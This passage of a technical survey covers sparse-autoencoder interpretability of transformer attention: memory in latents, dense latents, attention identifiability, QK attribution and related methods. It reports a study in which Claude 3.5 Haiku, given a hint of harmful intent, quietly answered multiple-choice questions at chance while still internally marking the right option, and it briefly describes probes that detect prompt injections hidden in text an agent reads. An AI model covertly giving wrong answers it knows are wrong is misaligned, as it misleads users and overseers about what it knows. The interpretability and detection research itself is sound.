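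On the residual stream, the learned memories were much shorter. The median $\lambda_j$ in Pythia-160M was about 0.13, which leaves less than 2% of a contribution after two tokens. One of the slow latents in Gemma 2 2B, a latent for cosmology terms, had a $\lambda_j$ of 0.918, so its state halves about every eight tokens. Training on sequences of 512 tokens instead of 32 raised the median in Pythia-160M only from 0.122 to 0.151. Larger models had longer memories, with a median of 0.338 in Pythia-12B, so results from the smallest models may understate the effect.

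The memory did not improve reconstruction. Luo and colleagues compared several designs trained on the same number of tokens, and also tested each one with its decoder limited to the 20 largest entries on each token.

| Design | Entries read per token (Pythia, Gemma) | Variance explained, all entries | Variance explained, 20 largest entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK SAE | 19, 20 | 93.1%, 72.9% | 92.9%, 71.7% |
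| Persistent SAE | 476, 560 | 93.3%, 72.5% | 92.1%, 68.9% |
| Temporal Feature Analysis | 2,661, 3,678 | 91.3%, 62.3% | 23.8%, 29.4% |

The Persistent SAE only matched an ordinary one, even with hundreds of extra entries from earlier tokens. Luo and colleagues' figures for Temporal Feature Analysis are worse than those Lubana and colleagues reported. The size of the gap is uncertain because Luo and colleagues trained it on half as many tokens and with a TopK step, and were comparing it with their own method.

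As with Temporal Feature Analysis, the memory mainly changes what can be read from the codes. Luo and colleagues joined one sentence from each of four school and university subjects and compared the codes of all pairs of tokens. For the slowest 1% of latents, the states were on average 0.57 more similar within a subject than across subjects, while the difference for the same latents' activations on single tokens was only 0.03. This result comes from one short text, but a separate linear-probe test on many joined texts also showed that the slowest latents carry most of the information about the subject.

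The researchers also tried detecting prompt injections, which are hostile instructions hidden in material an AI agent reads, such as an email. They replayed records of agents through Gemma 2 2B and trained a probe at the end of the suspicious passage. Ordinary SAE latents and fast latents detected the injection well at that point, but their accuracy fell towards chance as the text continued. The slow latents kept a clearer signal for up to 350 tokens. A state that halves every eight tokens retains almost nothing after 350, so this signal probably depends on slow latents firing again, unless some have far longer memories. Luo and colleagues suggest that both repeated firing and longer memories contribute. If repeated firing contributes more, the language model itself is carrying the information forward, and the slow latents make it easier to read.

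*LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (Song, Sun and colleagues, 2025) also lets latents influence one another. Each latent is a weighted sum of latents on earlier tokens and other latents on the same token, plus a noise term. Training penalises the size of the noise and the number of connections. The paper proves that data from this model determine the latents uniquely, up to their order and scale, if the connections are sparse enough and several other conditions hold. Ordinary SAEs have no such guarantee.

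The connections in these sparse reconstructions depend only on which latents are involved and how many tokens apart they are. An attention head attends to tokens based on their content, so the name it retrieves may be eight tokens back in one text and eight hundred in the next. A fixed weight for each distance can capture a pattern such as adjectives usually preceding nouns, but not a head that attends to the last mention of an aunt.

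### Measuring dilution directly

Researchers could test this directly with the public attention SAEs. For each head and position, they can compute the effective number of attended tokens, $1/\sum_s A_{t,s}^2$, and check whether the SAE's error on that head's part of $z$ rises with it. The error must be divided by the variance of the same activations, because a head that averages evenly over its tokens also produces smaller outputs as the text grows, which can make the raw error look stable or even improved. Models with rotary embeddings suit this test better than GPT-2 Small, where position vectors beyond the training length cause separate failures.

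Lieberum and colleagues found that the error in reconstructing attention outputs in Gemma 2 9B stays flat as more text accumulates. This error is averaged over all heads in the layer, so the outputs of a few heads that spread their attention widely could become steadily harder to reconstruct without changing the average much, especially if those outputs are small.

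## Features that are active almost all the time

An SAE has trouble with a head that averages over a long text because the head writes so many faint signals. It can also have trouble with a single signal that is present on nearly every token, because sparse dictionaries are designed for features that are absent most of the time. A token's position in the text is one such constant signal, since every token has a position.

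### What counts as dense

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) defines a latent as dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens. By comparison, the average latent in an SAE with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 50 fires on 0.3%.

The SAE's bias adds the same vector to every reconstruction and doesn't count toward any sparsity penalty or limit, so a feature with exactly the same strength on every token doesn't need a latent. A dense latent is useful only because its activation varies across tokens.

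The bias also differs from the mean activation $\bar x$. The two would be equal if the SAE had no latents. With latents, and if the bias enters only the decoder, the value that minimises the squared error is

$$b=\bar x-\sum_i \bar f_i\,d_i,$$

where $\bar f_i$ is the average activation of latent $i$ over all tokens. Dense latents tend to have the largest averages, so they move the bias furthest from the mean. This may partly explain an otherwise odd result. Sun and colleagues compared every latent's direction with the bias vector, at every layer of Gemma 2 2B, and found a group of dense latents that line up closely with it. The formula is only approximate for these SAEs, which also subtracted the bias before the encoder during training.

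A latent can also be dense because of how researchers trained the SAE, whatever the model represents. The firing rate alone can't reveal this.

### What each sparsity rule charges

An L1 penalty increases with the size of a latent's activation on each token. If a latent's activation never falls below 3, moving that 3 into the bias lowers the penalty on every token without changing the reconstruction. L1 training therefore pushes the constant part of a feature into the bias. TopK and JumpReLU SAEs lack this pressure because they limit the number of active latents, regardless of how large their activations are.

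The part of the signal that varies still adds to the L1 penalty, but two latents can represent it with a smaller penalty than one. For example, suppose a signal varies evenly between 0 and 2 along one direction. A single latent would need an average activation of 1. If the bias supplies a constant 1 instead, one latent can add the excess when the signal is above 1, and another, pointing the opposite way, can subtract the shortfall when it is below 1. Their activations then average 0.5 in total, which halves the L1 penalty.

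The pair also helps under JumpReLU training, which adds a fixed penalty to the loss for each active latent. With a penalty of 0.04, a latent lowers the loss only when it contributes more than 0.2. Each latent in the pair is active on 40% of tokens and neither is active on the remaining 20%, while a single latent would be inactive on only 10%.

TopK SAEs have no penalty but a limited number of places. Eight latents that fire on every token leave 24 places in a budget of 32. Latents that fire on only some tokens use up places in proportion to their firing rates. OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes four that recur in TopK SAEs for the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 Small:

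- One fires more and more strongly as the text goes on, on about 40% of tokens.
- One fires more strongly the earlier the token, excluding the first position, on about 35%.
- One responds to the first position but also fires on assorted other tokens, about 30% in all.
- One responds to repetition, on about 20%.

Together they use 1.25 places on the average token. The TopK rule probably distorts them as well, because the two position latents would apparently fire more often if it did not cut off their lower values. When a position latent stops firing, a reader can't tell whether the position changed or other latents were stronger.

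Under JumpReLU training, the number of active latents can vary from token to token, so eight latents that are always on don't necessarily displace others. They still add 8 to the L0, so if a researcher tunes the sparsity penalty to reach an L0 of 32, an average of 24 other latents are active on each token.

None of these rules specifically discourages dense latents. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, point out that an L0 penalty depends only on the average firing rate across the dictionary. A few latents that fire constantly incur no larger a penalty than many that fire rarely, as long as the total firing rate is the same.

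The rules differ in how much they favour moderate activations. Suppose an L1 penalty and a fixed penalty per active latent, as in JumpReLU, are both set so that activating a latent lowers the loss only above some value $\theta$. This requires an L1 weight of $2\theta$ and a fixed penalty of $\theta^2$. An activation of $1.5\,\theta$ then lowers the loss by $0.25\,\theta^2$ under L1 and by $1.25\,\theta^2$ under the fixed penalty, five times as much. A signal that is always present at moderate strength is therefore much more likely to get a latent under JumpReLU.

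The counts that Anthropic published in a 2024 comparison fit this reasoning for TopK as well. A TopK SAE with 50 active latents had 261 that fired on more than 1% of tokens, and one with 20 active latents had 54. An ordinary L1 SAE with an L0 of 38 had only 13, and a gated SAE with an L0 of 37 had 8. (The 1% cutoff is ten times lower than the one Sun and colleagues use.)

### Removing the dense directions

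Sun and colleagues tested whether dense latents come from the model or from SAE training. They trained a TopK SAE on the residual stream at layer 25, the last layer of Gemma 2 2B. They then removed the subspace spanned by its dense latents from the activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. As a control, they trained a third SAE after removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents instead.

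The SAE trained without the dense subspace learned almost no dense latents, while the control still learned many. The result held for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents. The number of dense latents stopped changing early in training, so longer training does not remove them.

If training produced dense latents from any data, new ones should have appeared after the deletion, so the experiment is good evidence that dense latents depend on something in the activations. It doesn't establish that the model has one dense feature for each dense latent, because deleting the subspace would also remove many sparse features if they were packed into those few dimensions. The control is also imperfect, since deleting the same number of latents may not remove the same amount of variance.

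*High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, an earlier workshop paper, reports that SAEs that start from different random weights learn the same dense subspace but divide it into different latents. A label on one dense latent may therefore describe an arbitrary direction within a real subspace.

Most dense latents come in opposite pairs, as the cost argument would predict. To measure this, Sun and colleagues multiplied the cosine similarity between two latents' encoder directions by the cosine similarity between their decoder directions, and recorded each latent's highest product with any other. Two exactly opposite latents score 1, because $(-1)\times(-1)=1$. Two identical latents would also score 1, but the researchers checked and found none. Most latents that fire on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. They also found the pattern in a JumpReLU SAE for a middle layer and in a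 TopK SAE for GPT-2.

### What the dense latents track

Sun and colleagues sorted the dense latents in the Gemma Scope SAEs for the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B into six classes. They used one SAE per layer, each with 16,384 latents.

| Class | Test for membership | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Strength along the latent's direction correlates with the distance from the start of the text, the last newline or the last full stop (rank correlation beyond ±0.4) | Sentence and paragraph position before layer 10; position in the text at all depths |
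| Context-binding | When steering along the latent changes the topic of the generated text, it changes to the expected topic more than 75% of the time | Middle layers |
| Nullspace | More than 20% of the encoder direction lies in the ten directions that affect next-token scores least | Last layers |
| Alphabet | At least 90 of the 100 tokens that the latent raises or lowers most share a first letter | Final layer |
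| Meaningful words | Whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb predicts firing (AUC above 0.75, where 0.5 is chance) | Mostly early layers |
| Principal component | Cosine similarity above 0.75 with the direction of greatest variance | One opposite pair |

The position latents are the strongest evidence for truly dense features. A model must track how far into a sentence it is to predict a full stop, and this is relevant at every token. One paragraph latent did not respond to extra newlines that the researchers inserted within a paragraph, so it seems to track real paragraph breaks rather than the newline character.

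The context-binding latents are harder to label because they fire on different topics in different texts. In one text, one latent of an opposite pair fired on facts about a casino and the other on the search for a buyer. In another text, the same pair fired on healthcare and on a press conference. To test whether the model uses these directions, Sun and colleagues pushed the activation towards one latent or the other while the model continued a text. A second language model then judged whether the continuation was closer to the phrases on which the first or the second latent had fired. For the best pairs, this judge was undecided in 2% to 5% of cases when the phrases came from the same text, but in 53% to 80% when they came from other texts.

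Some of that gap is expected, because a continuation resembles the text it continues more than it resembles other texts. Sun and colleagues also concede that the latents might represent some general property too abstract to name. If they are right about binding, though, the SAE reconstructs the direction well, but no fixed label for the direction is correct because its meaning changes with each text.

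The nullspace latents write to directions that the final matrix, which turns the residual stream into next-token scores, maps almost to zero. They can still affect the prediction because the model rescales the whole vector just before applying that matrix. A large component in one of these directions makes the vector longer, so the rescaling shrinks the other components and the prediction becomes less certain. Removing one pair of these latents made the predictions more certain, and the effect mostly disappeared when the researchers held the rescaling factor fixed. Removing other latents in this class had hardly any effect.

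The final layer's SAE has about 105 dense latents, of which 21 (20%) are alphabet latents. Each dense latent fires on at least 10% of tokens, so together they account for at least ten active latents on the average token. Across all layers, Sun and colleagues explained less than half of the dense latents. They suspect that some of the rest are noisy mixtures of sparse features.

### The case that they are failures

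Researchers first thought dense latents were noise, and they had some reason to. In a 2024 comparison, Anthropic found that a TopK SAE with 100 active latents per token had dozens of latents that fired on more than one token in ten and seemed largely uninterpretable. Dense latents were much less of a problem in sparser SAEs, so Anthropic recommended training for greater sparsity.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* interprets the opposite pairs as a training failure and conjectures that the less dense latent of a pair exists to cancel spurious activations of the denser one. Cancelling requires both latents to be active on the same token, but the workshop paper reports that its pairs never fire together. This is evidence against the conjecture, although the two papers examined different SAEs.

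Smith and colleagues supply the best evidence for the sceptical view. They added a term to the JumpReLU penalty that grows with the square of each latent's firing rate $p_i$, which gives a penalty of the form

$$\lambda\sum_i\left(p_i+\frac{p_i^2}{p_0}\right),$$

where $p_0$ sets the rate above which the squared term dominates. On layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, with 131,000 latents, this removed nearly all the dense latents and hardly changed the firing rates of the others. Reconstruction at a given L0 became only slightly worse. If dense latents were essential, a larger loss would be expected.

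The team also found that latents become less interpretable on average as their firing rate rises, at every sparsity level they tried. The usual interpretability score hides this because it weights all latents equally. In the final-layer SAE of Gemma 2 2B, a random sample of 30 latents has only about a one-in-six chance of including a dense one, even though at least ten dense latents are active on the average token. Smith and colleagues therefore weight each latent's score by how often it fires. With this weighting, their penalty mostly did better than the standard one, while the unweighted scores showed no clear pattern.

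They are unsure that the penalty is an improvement, because it may cut one dense latent into several less frequent ones that are just as hard to interpret. For example, with $p_0=0.1$, a latent that fires on 40% of tokens has a penalty of $0.4+1.6=2$, while four latents that split its tokens evenly have a combined penalty of 0.8. A commenter on their post objected that, if dense latents span a dense subspace, splitting them moves the dictionary further from the model's own features. A team member replied that something like this was quite plausible.

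The latents that replace a dense latent under the penalty could show whether it represented one dense feature or a mixture of sparse ones. If it represented one dense feature, such as position in the text, the new latents should point in nearly the same direction and each cover part of its range. If it was a mixture, they should point in different directions and each make sense on its own. The published results show that the dense latents disappear, but not what replaces them.

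Anthropic's view has shifted since 2024. In *Circuits Updates* (2025), Brian Chen and Josh Batson examined the ten densest features in a dictionary of 30 million, trained to reproduce the computations of the MLP layers in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found plausible interpretations for six, including features for content words, commas and tokens unlikely to end a sentence. A dictionary that large had room to split such features, so their presence suggests they have a function. Chen and Batson found no pairs of opposite features, but they saw no reason to expect any, because their dictionary describes what layers compute rather than what an activation contains.

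### Heads that attend to the first token

All of the classes above come from the residual stream. Attention outputs have their own likely source of an always-on signal, because many heads put most of their weight on the first token when they have nothing else to retrieve. If $v_s$ is a head's value vector at position $s$, its part of $z$ at position $t$ is

$$\sum_{s\ge 0}A_{t,s}\,v_s=v_0+\sum_{s\ge 1}A_{t,s}\,(v_s-v_0),$$

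because the weights sum to one. When every text begins with the same start token, the first term is a constant that the bias can hold.

The second term is the head's departure from its resting state, and its size determines where it appears in the reconstruction. Suppose the head normally rests on the start token but moves 0.8 of its weight to "Sally" at the second "Aunt". The output changes by $0.8\,(v_{\text{Sally}}-v_0)$. A sparse latent can represent this change without a dense latent if its direction is the difference between the two value vectors, because it then adds the name and subtracts part of the resting vector.

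Suppose the head always puts 1% of its weight on tokens other than the first. This changes the output by a hundredth of the distance between value vectors, which is too small to justify an active latent, so the change stays in the error term. A dense latent becomes worthwhile only if the head's weight on the first token varies widely across a large share of tokens. One example is a head whose weight on the first token falls gradually from 0.9 to 0.3 as the text gets longer. Its dense latent would also indicate position.

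Here too, the bias can differ from the mean. If the head rests on 95% of tokens, a bias equal to $v_0$ lets the SAE reconstruct the output on all of them without any latents, whereas the mean would be slightly off on each one.

In Qwen models the resting vector varies with the first token, so the SAE's bias alone cannot capture it. The SAE would also need something like a latent for "this text begins with 'The'", which would be active on every token of such texts. If one text in twelve begins that way, the latent would fire on about 8% of tokens, too few to count as dense under the 10% definition. An unusual first word would probably have no latent, so the SAE would make the same error throughout the text.

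Sparse models of attention sometimes use separate units to attend to the first token. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced each attention layer of Pythia-160M with about 6,000 small heads, each of which writes along a single direction, and kept the 64 most active on each token. Several of the learned heads attend to the first token. Whenever one of them is active, it takes a place that could have gone to a head that retrieves information. The limit on active units works as in a TopK SAE, although these heads are not SAE latents, since they compute their own attention.

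Lieberum and colleagues show a histogram of firing rates at different dictionary sizes for the residual stream after layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. A cluster of extremely frequent latents persists from 16,000 to 524,000 latents, while most other latents fire less often as the dictionary grows. This does not establish whether their attention SAEs have a similar cluster, because the residual stream also contains the outputs of the MLP layers and the embeddings.

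An attention SAE's L0 limits how many dense latents it can have, because the firing rates of all its latents add up to L0. If dense latents are those that fire on at least 10% of tokens, an SAE with an L0 of 3, such as the one Kissane and colleagues trained for layer 0 of GPT-2 Small, can have at most 30 among its 24,576 latents. At an L0 of 20, the limit is 200. The true numbers could be far lower, particularly because those SAEs used an L1 penalty.

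Some of the classes are more likely than others to appear in attention outputs. The topic of a passage can reach a token only through attention, and the same is true of absolute position in rotary models, whereas a token's part of speech depends largely on the token itself. Sun and colleagues speculate that some of the unexplained nullspace latents track the signal from heads that attend to the first token, which would link a dense latent in the residual stream directly to an attention output.

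Anyone with the public attention SAEs could test what dense latents represent, after finding them by counting how often each latent fires on ordinary text. For each dense latent, the lengths of its per-head slices show which heads contribute to it, and holding the attention pattern fixed shows how much of its activation comes from the first position. A dense latent that draws on one head and gets nearly all of its activation from the start token would represent that head at rest. If its activation came from tokens throughout the text, it would more likely represent a topic or a position.

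## What an output cannot say about where the head attended

The test for dense latents holds the attention pattern fixed, which requires knowing the pattern. A researcher can record it while running the model, but can't recover it from an SAE trained on attention outputs, because very different patterns can produce the same output.

### Two patterns with one output

Suppose a head can attend to three tokens, and the third token's value vector is midway between the other two, so $v_3=\tfrac12(v_1+v_2)$. The head writes the same vector, $\tfrac12v_1+\tfrac12v_2$, whether it splits its weight evenly between the first two tokens or puts all of it on the third. A softmax never gives a weight of exactly 0 or 1, but every pattern of the form $(a,\,a,\,1-2a)$ produces this output, including (0.45, 0.45, 0.10) and (0.05, 0.05, 0.90).

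With three tokens this takes a coincidence, but in a long text it is unavoidable. Let a head attend to $n$ source tokens with weights $a_s$, and let each value vector have $d$ numbers. Changing every weight by some amount $\delta_s$ gives another valid pattern with the same output if

$$\sum_s\delta_s v_s=0,\qquad \sum_s\delta_s=0,\qquad a_s+\delta_s\ge 0\ \text{ for every } s.$$

The first condition consists of $d$ linear equations, and the second adds one more. With $n > d+1$ source tokens, there are more unknowns than equations, so nonzero solutions exist, and the solutions fill a space of at least $n-d-1$ dimensions. Softmax weights are all positive, so any solution meets the third condition once it is scaled down far enough. A GPT-2 Small head has $d=64$, so whenever it has more than 65 source tokens, infinitely many attention patterns give the same output. With 1,024 source tokens,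 the alternatives fill at least 959 dimensions.

*On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) gave this proof and examined its consequences in BERT, an older Google model whose heads also write 64 numbers. Brunner and colleagues split each pattern into a part that affects the head's output and a part that cancels out, and called the first part effective attention. Effective attention was identical to the full pattern for texts shorter than 64 tokens, but the correlation between them fell as the texts got longer. In BERT's middle layers, the heads appear to attend heavily to a separator token, but that peak disappeared from the effective attention, so it had no influence on the output. Effective attention is not a pattern, because some of its weights can be negative. Brunner and colleagues concede this, and *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) raises it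 as an objection.

The proof doesn't guarantee that the alternative patterns are very different. If a head puts 0.999 of its weight on one token, the alternatives can't differ much unless that token's value vector is close to a weighted average of the others. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) also argues that an alternative should count only if the head could produce it from queries and keys. Under this much stricter test, a query of 64 numbers can produce at most a 64-dimensional family of patterns when the keys are fixed. Matching the output imposes 64 equations, so counting unknowns and equations no longer guarantees a second pattern. Someone who has the keys, the value vectors and the output might therefore be able to work out the pattern.

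An SAE's encoder receives only the attention output $z$, so two attention patterns that produce the same $z$ activate the same latents at the same strengths. This holds for any dictionary size, even if the SAE reconstructs $z$ perfectly. Recording the pattern separately solves only part of the problem, since a weight of 0.81 on "Sally" doesn't show what about "Sally" produced that weight.

### Writing a score as a sum of pairs

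Information about where a head attended is in its queries and keys, so Kamath and colleagues apply SAEs to the residual stream, from which each head computes both. They call their method QK attribution. They had also considered SAEs on attention outputs, but found that errors built up from layer to layer.

Let the SAE write the residual stream at the current token as $x_t=\sum_i f_i d_i+b+\varepsilon_t$ and at a source token as $x_s=\sum_j g_j d_j+b+\varepsilon_s$. With $W_{QK}=W_Q^\top W_K$, the attention score before scaling is

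$$x_t^\top W_{QK}\,x_s=\Bigl(\sum_i f_i d_i+b+\varepsilon_t\Bigr)^{\!\top}W_{QK}\Bigl(\sum_j g_j d_j+b+\varepsilon_s\Bigr).$$

Multiplying out the attention score gives one term for each pair of a query-side part and a key-side part. A pair of latents contributes $f_i\,g_j\,d_i^\top W_{QK}d_j$, and the other terms involve a bias or an error. The terms add up to the exact score if the researcher treats any normalisation before the queries and keys as linear.

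This example uses invented numbers for a head with only two dimensions, which computes a score between the second "Aunt" and "Sally". The vectors in brackets show each part after multiplication by $W_Q$ or $W_K$, and each cell is a dot product.

| Query side ("Aunt") | Latent "name of an aunt or uncle" (1, 0) | Latent "first name" (0, 1) | Bias (0, 0.5) | Error (0.4, −0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
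| Latent "the current token is Aunt" (2, 0) | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Bias (0, 1) | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| Error (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.1 |

The score is 5.45. Terms that involve an error add up to 1.95, or 36% of the score, although each error is only about a quarter as long as its query or key. The share is larger than a quarter because it includes terms with an error in the query, the key, or both.

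The key-side bias column adds 0.75 to the score at every token, including "Sally", so it has no effect on the attention pattern.

Suppose the text also mentions an Aunt Mary and the dictionary has no latents for individual names. The same two latents then fire as strongly on "Mary" as on "Sally". If the error at "Mary" contributes nothing, "Mary" scores 4.75, and the head gives "Sally" about twice as much weight ($e^{0.7}\approx 2$). The largest term for "Sally" is the 2.0 from the pair of latents about aunts, and that term is just as large for "Mary". The pair explains why the head attends to the names of aunts, but the head's preference for "Sally" over "Mary" comes entirely from the error column.

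Kamath and colleagues tested their account of the real prompt with an intervention. They chose the heads that accounted for most of the effect, roughly 3% to 10% of all heads, and reduced the "name of an aunt or uncle" features on "Sally" only where those heads computed their keys. Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead. When they held the attention patterns of the other heads fixed, they needed fewer than half as many heads for the same effect, apparently because other heads otherwise take over when some stop attending.

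In a variant with "Aunt Mary Sue", the model completes a second "Aunt Mary" with "Sue", and the scores showed two separate interactions. Query features for "Mary" matched key features for "token after Mary", and features for the names of aunts or uncles matched each other. The cross terms were weak, which suggests that the two interactions contribute independently to the head's attention to the same token. A dictionary trained on the output would show one copied name whether one interaction or both directed the attention.

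### Multiple choice

In the question about the Second World War, the options were (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The earlier graph showed only that the model answered "B" because information came from the "B" token. Kamath and colleagues suspected that the model first copies each option's letter onto that option's tokens and marks the right option with a "correct answer" feature. A head at the end of the prompt could then attend to the marked option and pick up its letter.

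The attention scores fit this account. "Correct answer" features on the key side raised the scores by interacting with the query-side bias and with features for being about to answer a multiple-choice question. So the heads tend to attend to correct answers in general, and more strongly when the model has to choose an option. The researchers then weakened the "correct answer" features on the tokens of option B, and in some cases also added them to the tokens of A or C. They took the resulting changes in the model's answer as confirmation of the mechanism.

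The same features can explain wrong answers. In a November 2025 follow-up, Anthropic researchers gave 129 two-option questions to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which answered all of them correctly. When a statement before the question implied that the user would do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance.

The "correct answer" feature was still more active on the right option in 93% of cases, so the model had not simply changed its assessment, but its answer-selecting heads no longer reliably attended to that option. Key-side features for detecting harm interacted negatively with a query-side feature called "refuse and redirect", which lowered the attention scores. This interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average of 1,000 random feature pairs, while the interaction between "refuse and redirect" and "correct answer" was negligible. Suppressing the "refuse and redirect"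 feature restored accuracy to 93%, even when it was suppressed only in the queries of some middle-layer heads.

The reverse test, weakening the harm feature on the correct option, did not consistently restore the right answer, whereas adding the feature to the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%. The researchers suggest that several harm features contribute. They also found that parts of the error term interact with the "refuse and redirect" feature in ways they haven't fully characterised. The list of feature pairs therefore identifies a major cause of the behaviour but doesn't fully explain it.

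"Correct answer" features can't be the whole mechanism for multiple choice. *“Correct Answer Features” Cannot Explain Multiple Choice Capabilities* argues that models also answer questions where an option's final tokens could not yet carry a "correct answer" feature, and that the heads involved seem to work similarly there. One example would be a prompt that lists the options before the question, because a model that processes text from left to right can't evaluate an option before it has processed the question. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, also separate determining the answer from producing its symbol. A "correct answer" feature helps only with determining the answer, unless the letter is already stored alongside it.

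### Yellow bananas and red ones

Kamath and colleagues also asked the model to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?" and to the same question with "red". They expected the model to recall the colour of bananas and compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence that it did. The information that reached the final answer came from similar features on the token "banana" in both prompts, but different heads carried it.

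What the researchers call concordance heads attended from "yellow" back to "banana", while discordance heads attended from "red" back to "banana". The combination of yellow and banana features raised the attention score in the concordance heads and lowered it in the discordance heads, and the combination of red and banana features did the reverse. The concordance heads then wrote a feature for plausible properties, and the discordance heads wrote one for statements that don't fit.

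An SAE on the attention outputs could well have a latent for each of these written features. Those latents would show that the model had judged the statement, but the comparison happens in the attention scores, before there is an output to reconstruct.

To test this, the researchers added a "red" feature and reduced a "yellow" one in the queries of both groups of heads, leaving the prompt unchanged. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Scaling up the output of a single head in either group could also flip the answer. Changing "No" to "Yes" through the concordance heads took a stronger intervention than changing "Yes" to "No" through the discordance heads. The researchers suggest that the model accepts a statement only after several checks succeed, but can reject it after one fails.

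The same heads had similar roles for "18+5=23?", where query-side features for numbers five apart interacted with a key-side feature for "5". The model again seemed to check a property of the sum without first computing it.

### What the pairs leave unexplained

Each of these decompositions explains one score, but the attention pattern depends on all the scores. A head can attend to a token because the token scores high or because every other token scores low. Kamath and colleagues can run QK attribution at every position, but they have no automatic way to find the negative terms that matter, so they look for them by hand. Subtracting the score at another token, as in the comparison of Sally and Mary, keeps the sum linear and removes constant terms, but it requires choosing that token.

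Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) describe a related problem in *HeadVis*. A head could prioritise one kind of token over another by giving the first kind higher scores, so that it attends to the second kind only when the text doesn't contain the first. Studying one pair of tokens at a time would not reveal this rule.

Their tool also shows that a correct explanation of single examples can be a poor guide to the next example. Claude 3.5 Haiku splits years from 1000 to 1999 into "1" and the last three digits, and one early head attends from the digits back to the "1". QK attribution on individual years pairs a feature for "1" with a feature for the particular digits, which suggests that the head treats all thousand years alike. But when the researchers varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986, a limit that no single attribution had revealed.

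Other examples make sense only with attribution. In a text about a trip to Zambia, a head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" with a weight of 0.87. The largest term in the score paired an Ivory Coast feature on the query side with a Zambian feature on "a". An earlier head had put the Zambian feature there after attending to the name of a Zambian charity. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" lowered the weight to 0.08. The head seems to attend between things that don't belong together, but Luger and colleagues think this is only part of what it does.

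The method is also limited in rotary models because no feature in the residual stream represents the part of a score that comes from distance. Error terms limit it too, since they contribute directly to the score and can prevent the next step, as they did for the "correct answer" features on 1945.

### Dictionaries trained on the pattern

QK attribution relies on SAEs trained to reconstruct the residual stream, not to explain attention. *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning* instead uses the attention pattern itself as the training target. It covers layers 2, 6 and 10 of GPT-2 Small.

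The method trains one dictionary to reconstruct the queries of all twelve heads in the layer and another to reconstruct their keys. Both take the normalised residual stream as input. The main loss is the KL divergence between the original patterns and the patterns computed from the reconstructed queries and keys. Two further losses do the same for patterns computed from reconstructed queries with original keys, and from original queries with reconstructed keys. Otherwise, the dictionaries could rotate queries and keys together without changing any score. A penalty keeps the activations sparse.

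A second training step finds out which entries interact. For head $h$, the score between a query with activations $f_i$ and a key with activations $g_j$ is

$$\sum_{i,j} f_i\,m^h_{ij}\,M^h_{ij}\,g_j,$$

with bias terms left out. $M^h_{ij}$ is the dot product of the two entries' output directions for that head, and $m^h_{ij}$ is a mask that starts at 1. Training pushes as many mask values as possible to zero while keeping the pattern close to the original.

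Each dictionary had 2,400 entries, with 14 to 20 active per token. Of the roughly 69 million combinations of query entry, key entry and head, the mask removed more than 99.9%, leaving between 25,000 and 51,000. That percentage exaggerates the sparsity because most of the removed combinations involve entries that never fire, but the researchers estimate that the mask still removes 80% to 90% of combinations when only live entries count. Splicing the reconstructed attention patterns into the model recovered almost all the performance it loses without its attention patterns.

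| Layer | Live query entries | Live key entries |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 144 | 524 |
| 6 | 157 | 256 |
| 10 | 270 | 466 |

The researchers explain that the numbers are small because much of the variance in queries and keys is irrelevant to attention. If the best token scores 8, another token gets almost no weight whether it scores −3 or −10. A dictionary trained to minimise squared error uses entries to represent that difference, while one trained on the pattern can leave it out. Queries and keys also carry traces of information that only later layers use. In an early comparison, dictionaries trained on squared error needed 16,000 entries to produce similarly accurate patterns. The size of the advantage is uncertain because the researchers did not spend much time on that comparison, and poor training may have left some entries in their own dictionaries inactive.

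The results in layer 10 show why a complete account needs both the scores and the outputs. Head 0 copies names, as in the name task, and head 7 performs copy suppression. The same pair of entries accounts for most of both heads' attention to names, so the heads attend for similar reasons but have opposite effects. Another query entry, which fires on titles that precede a name, also directs attention to names, but for a different reason.

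Some entries are dense, and one of the densest query entries interacts strongly with a key entry that fires only on the start token. This query entry seems to switch heads off by sending their attention to that token. The bias of an SAE on the output would mostly account for this. Many other entries were hard to interpret, and the researchers had not trained the dictionaries on a larger model to see how the number of entries grows.

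Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, avoid a dictionary altogether. They choose a feature in advance and collect, for each query $q$, one key $k^+$ that matches it on this feature and another key $k^-$ that doesn't, with everything else the same. The matrix

$$\mathbb E\,[q\,(k^+)^\top]-\mathbb E\,[q\,(k^-)^\top]$$

then isolates the directions in which a match on that feature changes the score. In small heads trained on an artificial task, the method recovered the right number of dimensions as long as the features together needed fewer dimensions than the head had. Exchanging two keys' coordinates in the recovered directions moved all the attention from one token to the other. Beyond that capacity the features overlapped, and the recovered dimensions no longer matched the true ones. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B,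 Lee and colleagues use the recovered directions to measure how much of a score each known feature explains and how much remains. The method can test a suspected reason for attending, but someone has to suspect it first.

### Scores read from the weights

All these methods need text to run the model on. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, calculate the interactions between latents from the weights alone. For two latents of a residual-stream SAE, their score in head $h$ of the next layer is

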